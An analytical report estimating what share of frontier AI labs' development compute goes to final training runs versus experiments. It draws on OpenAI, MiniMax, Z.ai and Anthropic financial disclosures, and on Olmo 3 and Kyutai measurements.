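# How frontier AI labs split compute between experiments and final training runs

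## What counts as a final training run and what counts as an experiment

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic use part of their computing power (compute) to serve customers and the rest to develop models. The available estimates suggest that only a minority of the compute for development goes to the training runs that produce released models. Labs use the remainder for experiments, generating training data and models that they never release.

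For years, labs have improved models largely by scaling up pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. As of late 2026, larger pretraining runs were still bringing gains worth their cost, and AI progress was continuing. If those gains stopped, labs could use the freed chips to run more experiments in parallel, and perhaps find a successor to current methods sooner. How much this would matter depends on how much compute final runs use today, and that amount varies a good deal with what counts as a final run.

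### From an idea to a release

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. A researcher who thinks a different mix of training text would make the next model better at mathematics might first train a small network on each mix for a few hours. Most such tests use very little compute. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analyzed the logs of 3,534 training runs behind Moshi, a speech model that the French lab Kyutai built over nine months. They measured each run in GPU-hours, the number of chips (graphics processing units) multiplied by the hours they ran, so eight chips running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours. About 42% of the runs used less than one chip-day each and together made up a negligible part of the total. Another 19 runs used more than three chip-years each and together made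 up 30% of the total.

If the new mix helps, the researcher repeats the test at larger sizes to see whether the gain holds. Near the end of this series, the lab tries out the recipe in derisking runs, which are often large, before it commits to the final training run.

Next, in pretraining, the network works through trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because its developers published the GPU-hours they used. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version on 6 trillion tokens took 1.05 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chip.

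GPU-hours show how long the chips ran and leave open how much arithmetic they did. The unit for arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, gives two ways to count FLOP. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the seconds they run, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the utilization, the fraction of that peak the chips achieve. The other formula starts from the model and holds approximately for large language models of the standard design: C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

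Together, the two formulas give Olmo's utilization. Training took about 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second, so in 1.05 million hours the chips could have done about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Utilization was therefore around 31%, within the 20–60% range that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, gives as typical for large models. (Monitoring tools often report a much higher "GPU utilization", which only shows that the chip was busy.) The research group Epoch AI puts the largest training run it knows of, xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 400 times Olmo's.

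A pretrained model can reliably do little besides continue text. Post-training turns it into a product. Developers first train it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model writes many attempts at a problem, called rollouts, a program or another model grades them, and an update makes the successful kind more likely. Reinforcement learning used to take a very small share of training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. Reinforcement learning takes a larger share for models that reason at length before answering, because each rollout is long. Rollouts for Olmo 3's reasoning variants averaged over 10,000 tokens.

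At Kyutai, the last steps before release were safety analyses and ablations, which used 11% of the project's total compute. In an ablation, researchers retrain a model with one component changed to see what that component contributed.

### The definitions

- Development compute is all the compute a lab uses to make models: research, experiments, data generation and training. Sources mostly call it research-and-development or R&D compute. It excludes serving customers.
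- A final training run is the pretraining and post-training that directly produced a released model.
- Experiment compute is whatever remains of development compute after one subtracts the final training runs. It takes in small tests and derisking runs, and also failed runs, synthetic data and unreleased models.
- Inference compute is compute used to run a trained model, for customers or inside the lab.

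The final-run share is spending on final training runs divided by spending on all development compute over a matched period. The matching matters because labs use the compute months before they release a model. For its OpenAI estimate, Epoch AI matched the company's 2024 spending with models released from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, an approach it calls a rough heuristic.

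These definitions cause two problems. First, experiment compute is a remainder, so outside estimates of it include any final runs the estimator misses. Epoch AI added together "training" and "research" in OpenAI's reported expenses because nobody outside the company knows where it draws the line between them. Second, inference compute overlaps with the other categories. Those are defined by what the compute is for, whereas inference is a kind of work, and labs do a lot of it during development.

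### Hard cases

If a hypothetical lab spends $100 million on development compute in a year, and $20 million of that goes to final runs, its final-run share is 20%.

Suppose that $15 million of the other $80 million went on a flagship model that the lab intended to release but scrapped because it disappointed. The run didn't lead to a release, so it counts as experiment compute and the share stays at 20%. If runs were classified by intention, the share would be 35%. Rules for measuring a model's training compute also differ on whether to count discarded versions. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, excludes them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that they should be included, because training several versions and keeping the best is an integral part of making the best one. Classifying by outcome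 is practical because outsiders can see releases but mostly can't see intentions. However, it understates how many chips a lab would free up by giving up on ever-larger runs, since a scrapped flagship ties up the same large block of chips as a successful one.

An unreleased teacher model raises a similar problem. Suppose the lab spends $25 million on a very large model, keeps it private, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that it releases, a technique called distillation. The teacher counts as experiment compute because only the smaller model's run directly produced a release. Counting the teacher as part of the final run would raise the share from 20% to 45%. The Commission's guidelines also leave out the teacher's training. Casper and colleagues object that this makes models look far cheaper than they were, citing the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its developers reported direct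 costs of under $6 million, which excluded the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped train it. The boundary is also somewhat arbitrary, since releasing the teacher a year later would move the $25 million from experiments to final training without any change in the computation.

In the one case with good measurements, the final runs' share of compute depends most on how one classifies synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another. Olmo's developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips to generate and filter such data. Morrison and colleagues left those hours out of their 8.34 million total because the AMD chips do much less work per hour than H100s. Energy gives a rough common measure. Based on their emissions figures, which are proportional to energy, the final runs account for 19% of the total if the synthetic data is left out, 16%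 if it counts as experiment compute, and 32% if it counts as part of the final runs.

Official advice also conflicts on synthetic data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not public, including discarded samples. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues had recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data. Their test includes a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. Generating a stock of synthetic text does neither, since the lab could use the text to train any number of models. The same reasoning supports treating it as experiment compute in this report.

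Rollouts in reinforcement learning resemble synthetic data, but they pass the test for final-run compute because the model under training generates them at its current level of skill, and they lose much of their value for training a different model. So the rollouts that trained a released model belong to its final run, and rollouts from trial runs are experiment compute. For Olmo 3, moving the final runs' rollouts into experiment compute would lower the final runs' share of GPU-hours only from 17.8% to 16.9%, because reinforcement learning was a small part of those runs. Within the reinforcement learning, generating rollouts was the bottleneck, and the chips that updated the model sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for more. Erben and colleagues describe an extreme case in AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³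 FLOP and training on it about 10¹¹, so a count without self-play would miss more than 99% of the computation.

A base model reused in several releases should count once, the rule Denain and Wu (2026) follow in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Each of Olmo's two base models, for example, underlies an instruction-following version and a reasoning version. Charging the base to both would raise the final-run share from 18% to 34% by counting 1.37 million GPU-hours twice. Timing remains a problem. If a lab spends this year releasing updates to a base it pretrained last year, this year's share looks very low and last year's correspondingly high. The updates also don't need much compute. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter reasoning version added less than 9% to the compute used for its base. That is far below the threshold in the European Commission's *General FAQ*,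 under which an outside company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The newest case is AI agents that do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of agent inference a day at customer prices, and that researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Those prices may overstate what the compute costs the company. Agent inference of this kind helps make models, so it is development compute, on the experiment side, but a company could just as easily record it as inference, along with its customers' queries. If the invented lab had left out $10 million of agent use by doing this, including it would lower the final-run share from 20% to about 18%. The effect is modest for now, but it would grow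 with the use of agents.

### Shares of money and shares of arithmetic

The split between experiments and final runs depends on whether compute is measured in dollars or in operations performed. The invented lab pays $2 per GPU-hour for H100s in both cases. Chip utilization is 40% in its final runs but 20% in its experiments, because jobs crash, researchers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between runs. Each dollar spent on experiments therefore buys half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs.

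| | Final runs | Experiments | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | $20 million | $80 million | 20% |
| GPU-hours | 10 million | 40 million | 20% |
| FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 33% |

A lab can thus spend a fifth of its money on final runs but do a third of its arithmetic on them. On identical chips, the final runs' share of FLOP is rs / (rs + 1 − s), where s is their share of GPU-hours and r is their utilization divided by that of experiments.

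The final-run share of spending also differs from its share of GPU-hours when chips differ in price. If half of the experiment hours ran on older chips that cost $1 an hour and have a third of the peak speed, the final-run share would be 25% of spending, still 20% of GPU-hours, and 43% of FLOP.

Lower utilization in research would make the gap between development and final runs smaller in FLOP than in dollars or GPU-hours, because inefficient experiments do less arithmetic per dollar. Denain and Wu describe this effect correctly, but Morrison and colleagues write that it would make the gap even larger in FLOP.

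Experiments may not use chips less efficiently than final runs. Generating rollouts for reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pretraining, and for reinforcement learning 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix. A final run that consists largely of reinforcement learning could therefore be less efficient than a set of small pretraining experiments. If its utilization were half that of the experiments, a 20% share of GPU-hours would be an 11% share of FLOP.

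The best measure depends on the question. Legal thresholds for AI models are set in FLOP. Spending or GPU-hours are better for estimating the effect of a pretraining stall, because a lab that cancels a run gets the chips back no matter how efficiently it was using them.

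## Estimates of the final run's share at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

The main outside estimates of the final-run share cover OpenAI and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. They put final training runs at 9.6% of spending on development compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Each share is the estimated cost of training the models the company released, divided by the company's total for that spending, which comes from documents it prepared for investors. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai are fairly reliable because both companies disclosed their spending when they went public. OpenAI's total was reconstructed from press reports.

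### OpenAI's development compute in 2024

In September 2024, journalists saw some of the financial documents OpenAI was showing investors to raise money. Isaac and Griffith (2024) reported in The New York Times article *OpenAI projects its revenue to increase to $11.6 billion next year* that the company expected revenue of about $3.7 billion and a loss of roughly $5 billion that year. Its biggest cost was computing power from Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024).

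Epoch AI took its breakdown of OpenAI's compute costs from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. It also listed $1 billion of research compute, amortized over "multiple years".

Amortizing a cost means spreading it over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI was using a two-year schedule, so it took the $1 billion to be half the cost and estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Adding the $3 billion for training gives $5 billion of development compute.

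The two-year schedule is a guess. It is also unclear what OpenAI was amortizing, since companies usually amortize things they own and OpenAI rented nearly all its chips. Doubling the $1 billion charge assumes that all of it came from purchases made in 2024. If some came from 2023 purchases, OpenAI bought less than $2 billion of research compute in 2024. For example, if it bought the same amount in both years, each year would contribute $500 million to the charge, and the 2024 purchases would total $1 billion. A two-year schedule is therefore compatible with a total between $4 billion and $5 billion.

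The documents were also partly forecasts, because the last quarter of 2024 hadn't happened yet. Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue. With $3.7 billion in revenue and heavy losses, OpenAI must have spent well over $4 billion, which is consistent with roughly $6 billion of recorded compute costs. This supports the overall level of spending but doesn't show how much of it went to development. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* later reported that OpenAI's audited accounts put all research and development in 2024 at $7.81 billion. That category normally includes salaries, so it could include $5 billion of compute, but not much more than $7 billion.

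### What GPT-4.5 cost

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced by the end of March 2025. These include GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo, the December 2024 preview of the reasoning model o3, and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 accounts for around four-fifths of the estimated total.

OpenAI hasn't published the size of that run. Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips than about the amount of computation, so it estimated the cost from the number of chips, the length of the run and the rental price. The chips were probably in a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona, which Epoch AI had studied in satellite images. The run probably lasted from May to September 2024.

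| | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,200 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The geometric midpoint is the square root of the low value times the high value. It suits quantities like these, where an estimate could be too high or too low by some factor. Multiplying the midpoints gives

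63,200 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million.

The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at their low values and $1.19 billion if all three were at their high values. Epoch AI's midpoints are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction on all three. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve), there is an 80% chance that the run cost between about $205 million and $750 million.

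Epoch AI has used different cost figures for this run. A note in its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost slightly below the roughly $500 million that xAI spent on Grok 4. The main text uses $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining to illustrate a point about post-training. At $200 million, OpenAI's final-run share would be about 6%.

Pricing the whole cluster requires no guess about utilization, since a rented chip costs the same whether it is busy or idle. But it counts every chip on every day toward the run's cost. If researchers used part of the cluster for experiments during those months, some of the $390 million went to experiments, and the final run's true share is lower.

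### What the other models cost

For the rest of OpenAI's models, Epoch AI estimated the arithmetic and converted it to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

H and U are again peak speed and utilization, and the 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

GPT-4o is the largest of these models. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a geometric midpoint of 2.2 × 10²⁵. An H100 running at 30% utilization, which is typical for large runs, does about 1.07 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour. At the midpoint, the run would have taken 21 million chip-hours and cost about $44 million at $2.12 per chip-hour.

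The same calculation gives about $6 million for GPT-4o mini, whose range is 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, and about $20 million for Sora Turbo, whose range is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP because Epoch AI knew so little about it. Epoch AI assumed that training the reasoning models, from o1-preview to the o3 preview, used 1% to 30% as much compute as training their base models. For a group of other releases, mostly updates of GPT-4o, it assumed 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute. At the midpoints, these two groups add only about $7 million if each is treated as a single item.

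Altogether the other models come to about $78 million. Adding GPT-4.5 gives $470 million, close to the $480 million implied by the published share of 9.6%. (Epoch AI usually rounds this to $500 million, or 10%.)

### How far the OpenAI estimate can bend

If final runs cost $480 million, the assumed amortization period doesn't change their share much. With a one-year schedule, the total is $4 billion and the share is 12%. The share falls to 9.6% with two years and 8% with three. The GPT-5 article mentions four years as an alternative, which would lower the share to about 7%.

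The training cost estimates are more uncertain. To make up half of the $5 billion, final runs would have to have cost $2.5 billion, about five times the estimate. If every input for every model were at the top of Epoch AI's range, including the price of $3 an hour, and utilization were still 30%, final runs would have cost about $1.8 billion, or 37% of the total. Adding a one-year amortization schedule would raise the share only to 46%.

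A bigger worry is that some of the $5 billion may not have been development compute. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet* (2024) summarized an earlier report by The Information, in which a person familiar with OpenAI's computing cluster put inference at around $4 billion for the year. The investor documents gave a figure of $1.8 billion. The sources may have counted different things, or the plans may have changed. But OpenAI also had some reason to label spending as training, because it was emphasizing to investors a measure of profit that left out the cost of training models, according to TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position*. If the $4 billion figure was right and the missing $2.2 billion was counted as training or research, development compute would have been $2.8 billion and the final-run share 17%.

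The claim that final runs took a minority of OpenAI's development compute in 2024 looks robust. The 10% estimate is much less certain, and a share of about 5% to 20% seems plausible.

The share also depends heavily on what OpenAI released. If it had not released GPT-4.5, the whole run would have counted as experiment compute and the share would have dropped to about 2%, even though the computation was the same. One company's share can also change from year to year. Projections put OpenAI's development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, up from $5 billion, while GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. If final runs had again cost $480 million, their share would have been about 5%.

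### The listing documents of MiniMax and Z.ai

In March 2026, Denain and Wu investigated whether OpenAI's compute split was unusual. MiniMax and Z.ai had both gone public in Hong Kong that January and disclosed their spending on research and development compute in their listing documents. They also publish most of their models, which makes their training runs easier to estimate than OpenAI's.

MiniMax makes language, video, speech and music models. It reported $180.3 million of research and development expenses for the first nine months of 2025, including $142.4 million for cloud services related to training. This cloud category is close to the definition of development compute used here because it covers training, experiments with model designs, prototypes and large-scale evaluation, while MiniMax records the cost of serving customers separately. Using this figure also doesn't require assuming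 an amortization schedule.

Z.ai's figure is less complete because it covers fees paid to outside compute providers but leaves out the cost of hardware that Z.ai owns or leases. The omitted cost is probably modest, since depreciation on all of Z.ai's property and equipment was only about $38 million in 2024. Leaving it out makes the total too low and the final run's share slightly too high.

Denain and Wu matched spending with models released over a period that started one quarter later. They compared MiniMax's spending from October 2024 through September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai, they compared spending from July 2024 through June 2025 with models released from October 2024 through September 2025.

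| | Spending period | Final-run share | Factor by which final runs would have to exceed the estimate to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 9.6% | 5.2 |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | 22.6% | 2.2 |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | 12.3% | 4.1 |

Denain and Wu give MiniMax's spending as $141 million, which matches calendar 2024, but MiniMax spent about $180 million over the period they describe. Their other figures fit the larger number better. They estimate that the video model Hailuo 02 cost $18 million to train and accounted for about 40% of MiniMax's final runs. That implies final runs of about $45 million, which is 25% of $180 million but 32% of $141 million. So the published 22.6% is probably based on the period they describe, and the $141 million is included for comparison with OpenAI's spending in 2024.

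The $216 million Denain and Wu give for Z.ai also looks like a figure for calendar 2024. According to NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a commentary on the listing document, compute made up about 70% of Z.ai's research and development expenses. That share comes to $213 million for 2024 and about $285 million for the period they describe. If they did divide by the smaller totals, correcting this would lower the shares to about 18% for MiniMax and 9% for Z.ai.

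The choice of lag has the opposite effect. Both companies were increasing their spending, so matching the same models to an earlier period gives a smaller total and a larger share. With calendar 2024 as the spending period, MiniMax's share would be about 29% and Z.ai's about 16%. A one-quarter lag seems short for a large model. GPT-4.5's run probably ended in September 2024, but OpenAI didn't release it until February 2025.

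### How Denain and Wu priced the training runs

Denain and Wu used the FLOP formula for MiniMax and Z.ai. They took compute estimates from Epoch AI's model database and assumed that the companies trained on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and slower connections between chips. They therefore assumed utilization of only 15–35% in pretraining. They set the price at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour.

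To combine these uncertainties, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a utilization, a price and any missing FLOP counts at random from their ranges, calculates the cost of the final runs, and repeats this 50,000 times. The median result is the estimate, and the spread of results shows how uncertain it is.

Within each of the 50,000 draws, Denain and Wu applied the same price and utilization to every model. They reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period, so if MiniMax got cheap chips for one model, it probably got them for the others. This makes the final range wider and better reflects the uncertainty, because an overestimate for one model can't cancel an underestimate for another. Doubling the assumed hourly price doubles the estimated share, because the company's total is a fixed sum that it actually paid.

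The article gives two utilization ranges for reinforcement learning, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. Their geometric midpoints are 10% and about 3%, so the same reinforcement learning costs roughly three times as much under the appendix's range. The effect on the final runs' share depends on how much reinforcement learning the companies did. If it made up a tenth of the FLOP in MiniMax's final runs, and the rest ran at the midpoint of the pretraining range, switching from the main text's range to the appendix's would raise the cost of the final runs by 44%. Switching ranges would then change the published 22.6% share to about 33% if it was calculated with the main text's range, or to about 16% if it was calculated with the appendix's.

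### The Hailuo problem

Hailuo 02 is the largest single source of uncertainty for MiniMax. The company disclosed too little for a precise estimate of the compute, so Denain and Wu gave the cost a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They consider their $18 million midpoint reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue, and companies tend to spend more on training models that matter more commercially. (They describe this as revenue for 2025, but it covers the first nine months: $17.5 million out of $53.4 million.)

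Revenue is a weak guide to training costs. A video model might sell well because it has few competitors, or cost a lot to train before it earns any revenue. With the $180 million total and everything else held fixed, MiniMax's final-run share would be about 15% at the low end of the interval and about 41% at the high end.

Denain and Wu also calculated the share without the Hailuo models and got about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%, which would put MiniMax close to OpenAI and Z.ai. But this calculation removes Hailuo's final runs while leaving its experiments in the total, which necessarily lowers the share. They acknowledge this and treat the result as a lower bound. If Hailuo accounted for the same fraction of MiniMax's experiment compute as of its final-run compute, removing it from both would leave the share unchanged at 22.6%.

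### Whether final runs are a minority at all three

Denain and Wu conclude that the OpenAI result was not a fluke. That seems right, though the evidence is uneven. They leave out models that the companies sold directly to customers without a public release, and expect this to make little difference, either because the largest models were public or because the private ones were light modifications of them. A large private model at any of the three companies would raise that company's share if it were counted as a release.

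These estimates measure final runs' share of spending, and their share of arithmetic operations (FLOP) may be higher. If final runs achieved twice the utilization of experiments, they would account for 18% of FLOP at OpenAI, 37% at MiniMax and 22% at Z.ai.

How synthetic data is classified could matter just as much. For the open model family Olmo 3, counting it as part of the final runs doubled their share. Nobody outside the three companies knows how much they spent on synthetic data. If counting it also doubled the share at these companies, final runs would take 19% of spending at OpenAI, 45% at MiniMax and 25% at Z.ai. With both adjustments, they would take 32% of FLOP at OpenAI and 39% at Z.ai, but 62% at MiniMax.

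Final runs could have been most of OpenAI's spending only if the estimate contained an implausible number of errors, and Z.ai's estimate would need nearly as many. For MiniMax, two assumptions that are each fairly reasonable would be enough to make final runs the majority. They were probably a minority of its spending, but the evidence for this is much weaker than a table with one decimal place suggests.

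The sample is also small. It includes only three companies, whose finances became public, which may make them unrepresentative, and it leaves out Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The figures are already old. MiniMax has since increased its spending on research and computing capacity, and its adjusted net loss more than doubled to $293 million in the first half of 2026, according to Caixin Global's *MiniMax's Revenue Jumps 280% as Business Customers Drive Growth* (2026).

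### Do followers need fewer experiments?

Denain and Wu use the differences between the companies to test whether labs that are catching up need less compute for experiments. A lab at the frontier has many research directions to choose from and has to run experiments to find out which ones work. A follower can skip many of those experiments by reading papers, hearing rumors, studying how a leading model behaves, or training on that model's outputs. Sometimes it only needs to know that something can be done. If followers save compute on experiments this way, final runs should take a larger share of their development compute.

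MiniMax fits the idea that companies that learn from a leader spend a larger share of their compute on the final run. Its share is more than twice OpenAI's, and there is independent evidence that it learned from a leader: Anthropic has accused it of using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models to distill them. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's, though there are hints that it learned from a leader too. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu put little weight on this because GLM-5 could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

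They call the evidence inconclusive, but it may be even weaker. The one case in favor depends on the cost of Hailuo 02, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. OpenAI's low share depends on what it spent on GPT-4.5 and on its decision to release the model. The companies also differ in ways unrelated to being ahead or behind. For example, MiniMax trains separate models for text, video, speech and music, which could raise or lower the final run's share.

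The test itself is also flawed, because a follower can save on final runs as well as on experiments, for example by training a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. The final run's share rises only if the follower saves proportionally more on experiments. Suppose a leader spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on final runs, and a follower spends a tenth as much on each. The follower has avoided $810 million of experiments, but its final-run share is still 10%. Z.ai's share is therefore compatible with large savings from following.

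Absolute spending is more informative than the final run's share. MiniMax spent around $140 million on experiments over the twelve months covered, and Z.ai perhaps $190 million to $250 million, compared with about $4.5 billion at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai each released a series of large models on a few percent of OpenAI's experiment budget. This suggests that followers can get by with far less experimentation, but they may also just have had less money to spend. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how close their models came to OpenAI's and how many of the experiments they skipped were ones OpenAI had already run.

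## What company disclosures and openly documented models add

The estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai end in 2025, and the leading labs' compute budgets have multiplied since. Checking whether final runs still account for a minority of development compute requires both the cost of those runs and the total. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed a good deal about their total spending but very little about the cost of particular runs. Some developers of open models have published both numbers, though for much smaller models.

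### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

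This total includes both compute for serving customers and compute for making models. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of the money went to research and development, and estimates that less than a third went to serving customers. A third of the total is just under $3 billion. If everything else went to research and development, Anthropic spent at least $6 billion on development compute in six months, more than OpenAI's estimated total for all of 2024.

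There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Anthropic's revenue for the half-year was $16.286 billion, so serving customers would have cost it less than 19 cents per dollar of revenue, compared with an equivalent estimate of 60 cents for 2025. Serving a model does get cheaper, and Anthropic may have been able to charge more for its newer models, but the two figures may also classify compute differently. For example, if Anthropic recorded the compute for free accounts as a marketing cost, the remainder would include that compute, and treating all of it as development would overstate development compute.

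The split between development and customers also doesn't isolate final runs, because the $6 billion includes both final runs and experiments. To make up most of that sum, final runs would have to cost more than $3 billion in half a year, or six times the roughly $500 million that Epoch AI attributes to xAI's Grok 4.

I would be wary of treating that as proof for any lab whose budget is growing this quickly, were the figure to stand alone.

 

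Grok 4 came out in mid-2025. If the cost of the largest runs had since quadrupled, as Anthropic's compute bill nearly did, one such run would cost $2 billion, and two would be enough to put final runs in the majority at Anthropic. Final runs were probably still a minority there in early 2026, but the evidence for this comes more from other labs and earlier years than from the filing.

### The 2025 breakdown

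Epoch AI broke down 2025 spending at the three companies with usable data. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures come from their listing documents, and the Anthropic figures come from reporting by The Information in December 2025.

| Millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference for customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
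| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | Not separated | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Development as a share of these two kinds of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

Epoch AI calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses of $9.7 billion. It counted the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as development compute. For inference, it used the reported gross margin of 40%, which means the direct costs of providing the service were the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion.

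The later filing makes it possible to check the sum. Development and inference come to $6.8 billion for the year. The investment-research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $4.381 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025. That leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, a believable increase from $2.05 billion the quarter before.

The check does not show how the $6.8 billion divides between inference and development compute. Direct costs usually include expenses such as payment fees and customer support, so inference compute may have been less than $2.7 billion. If so, and if the total is right, development compute was more than $4.1 billion.

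Anthropic's final training runs in 2025 would have had to cost over $2 billion combined to make up half of its development compute. That is about five times Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5. Even spread across the several models Anthropic released that year, the total looks hard to reach.

### Growth makes the matching harder

Anthropic's compute spending has been quadrupling each year and OpenAI's has been tripling, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

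Some of the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending reflects higher prices, so its supply of compute grew more slowly than its spending. Sacra reports that Anthropic attributed a fall in its profit margin that quarter mainly to $5 billion of short-term compute, which costs more than compute bought under long contracts.

Fast growth also makes any estimate of the final-run share depend heavily on the dates used. Spending that quadruples each year rises 41% each quarter. Matching the same models with spending from one quarter earlier would raise a 10% share to 14%, and using spending from two quarters earlier would raise it to 20%. An outsider who doesn't know when a run took place can easily be off by that much. Estimating the final-run share for 2026 would require the dates of the runs as well as their cost.

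### One week inside Anthropic

Anthropic has also directly measured how it divided its development compute during the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. It published the measurement that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, days after chief executive Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company tracks compute because its allocation shows where developers are concentrating their efforts and because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research.

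Safety research took about 6% of development compute that week. News reports differ on what a second figure, about 12%, measures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of development compute. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes it as safety's share of the compute used for AI-driven research.

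IT之家's reading is more likely to be right. Anthropic described both percentages as conservative because it had left out work that improves both safety and capabilities, and the compute for its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. Those omissions would make a safety share too low, but they wouldn't affect the share of compute going to AI-driven research.

The difference matters because the compute agents use for research counts as experiment compute. If EconoTimes were right, Anthropic would have disclosed how much of its development compute goes to this research. On the other reading, that share remains unknown. IT之家 also reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but the share of compute used for that work could be much larger or smaller.

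Both percentages separate safety research from all other uses of compute, so neither shows how much went to final training runs. Most experiments would fall under other uses, along with most of the training of a new flagship model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes more detailed disclosures for auditing labs, but these would still put experiments and the training of more capable models in one category.

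A week is also too short a period to measure the final-run share. Suppose a lab does one final run a year, using half its development chips for three months. The share is 50% in any week during the run and zero in other weeks, but 12.5% over the year.

The snapshot is more useful for showing scale. Anthropic spent an average of about $750 million a week on compute in the third quarter. If two-thirds of that was for development, a week of development compute cost about $500 million, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for all the final runs it matched to OpenAI's 2024 spending.

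### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, out of roughly $34 billion in total spending, according to audited accounts reported by the Financial Times. The $19 billion is a poor denominator for estimating the share of compute used for final training runs, because research and development spending normally includes researchers' salaries and stock awards, which are large at OpenAI.

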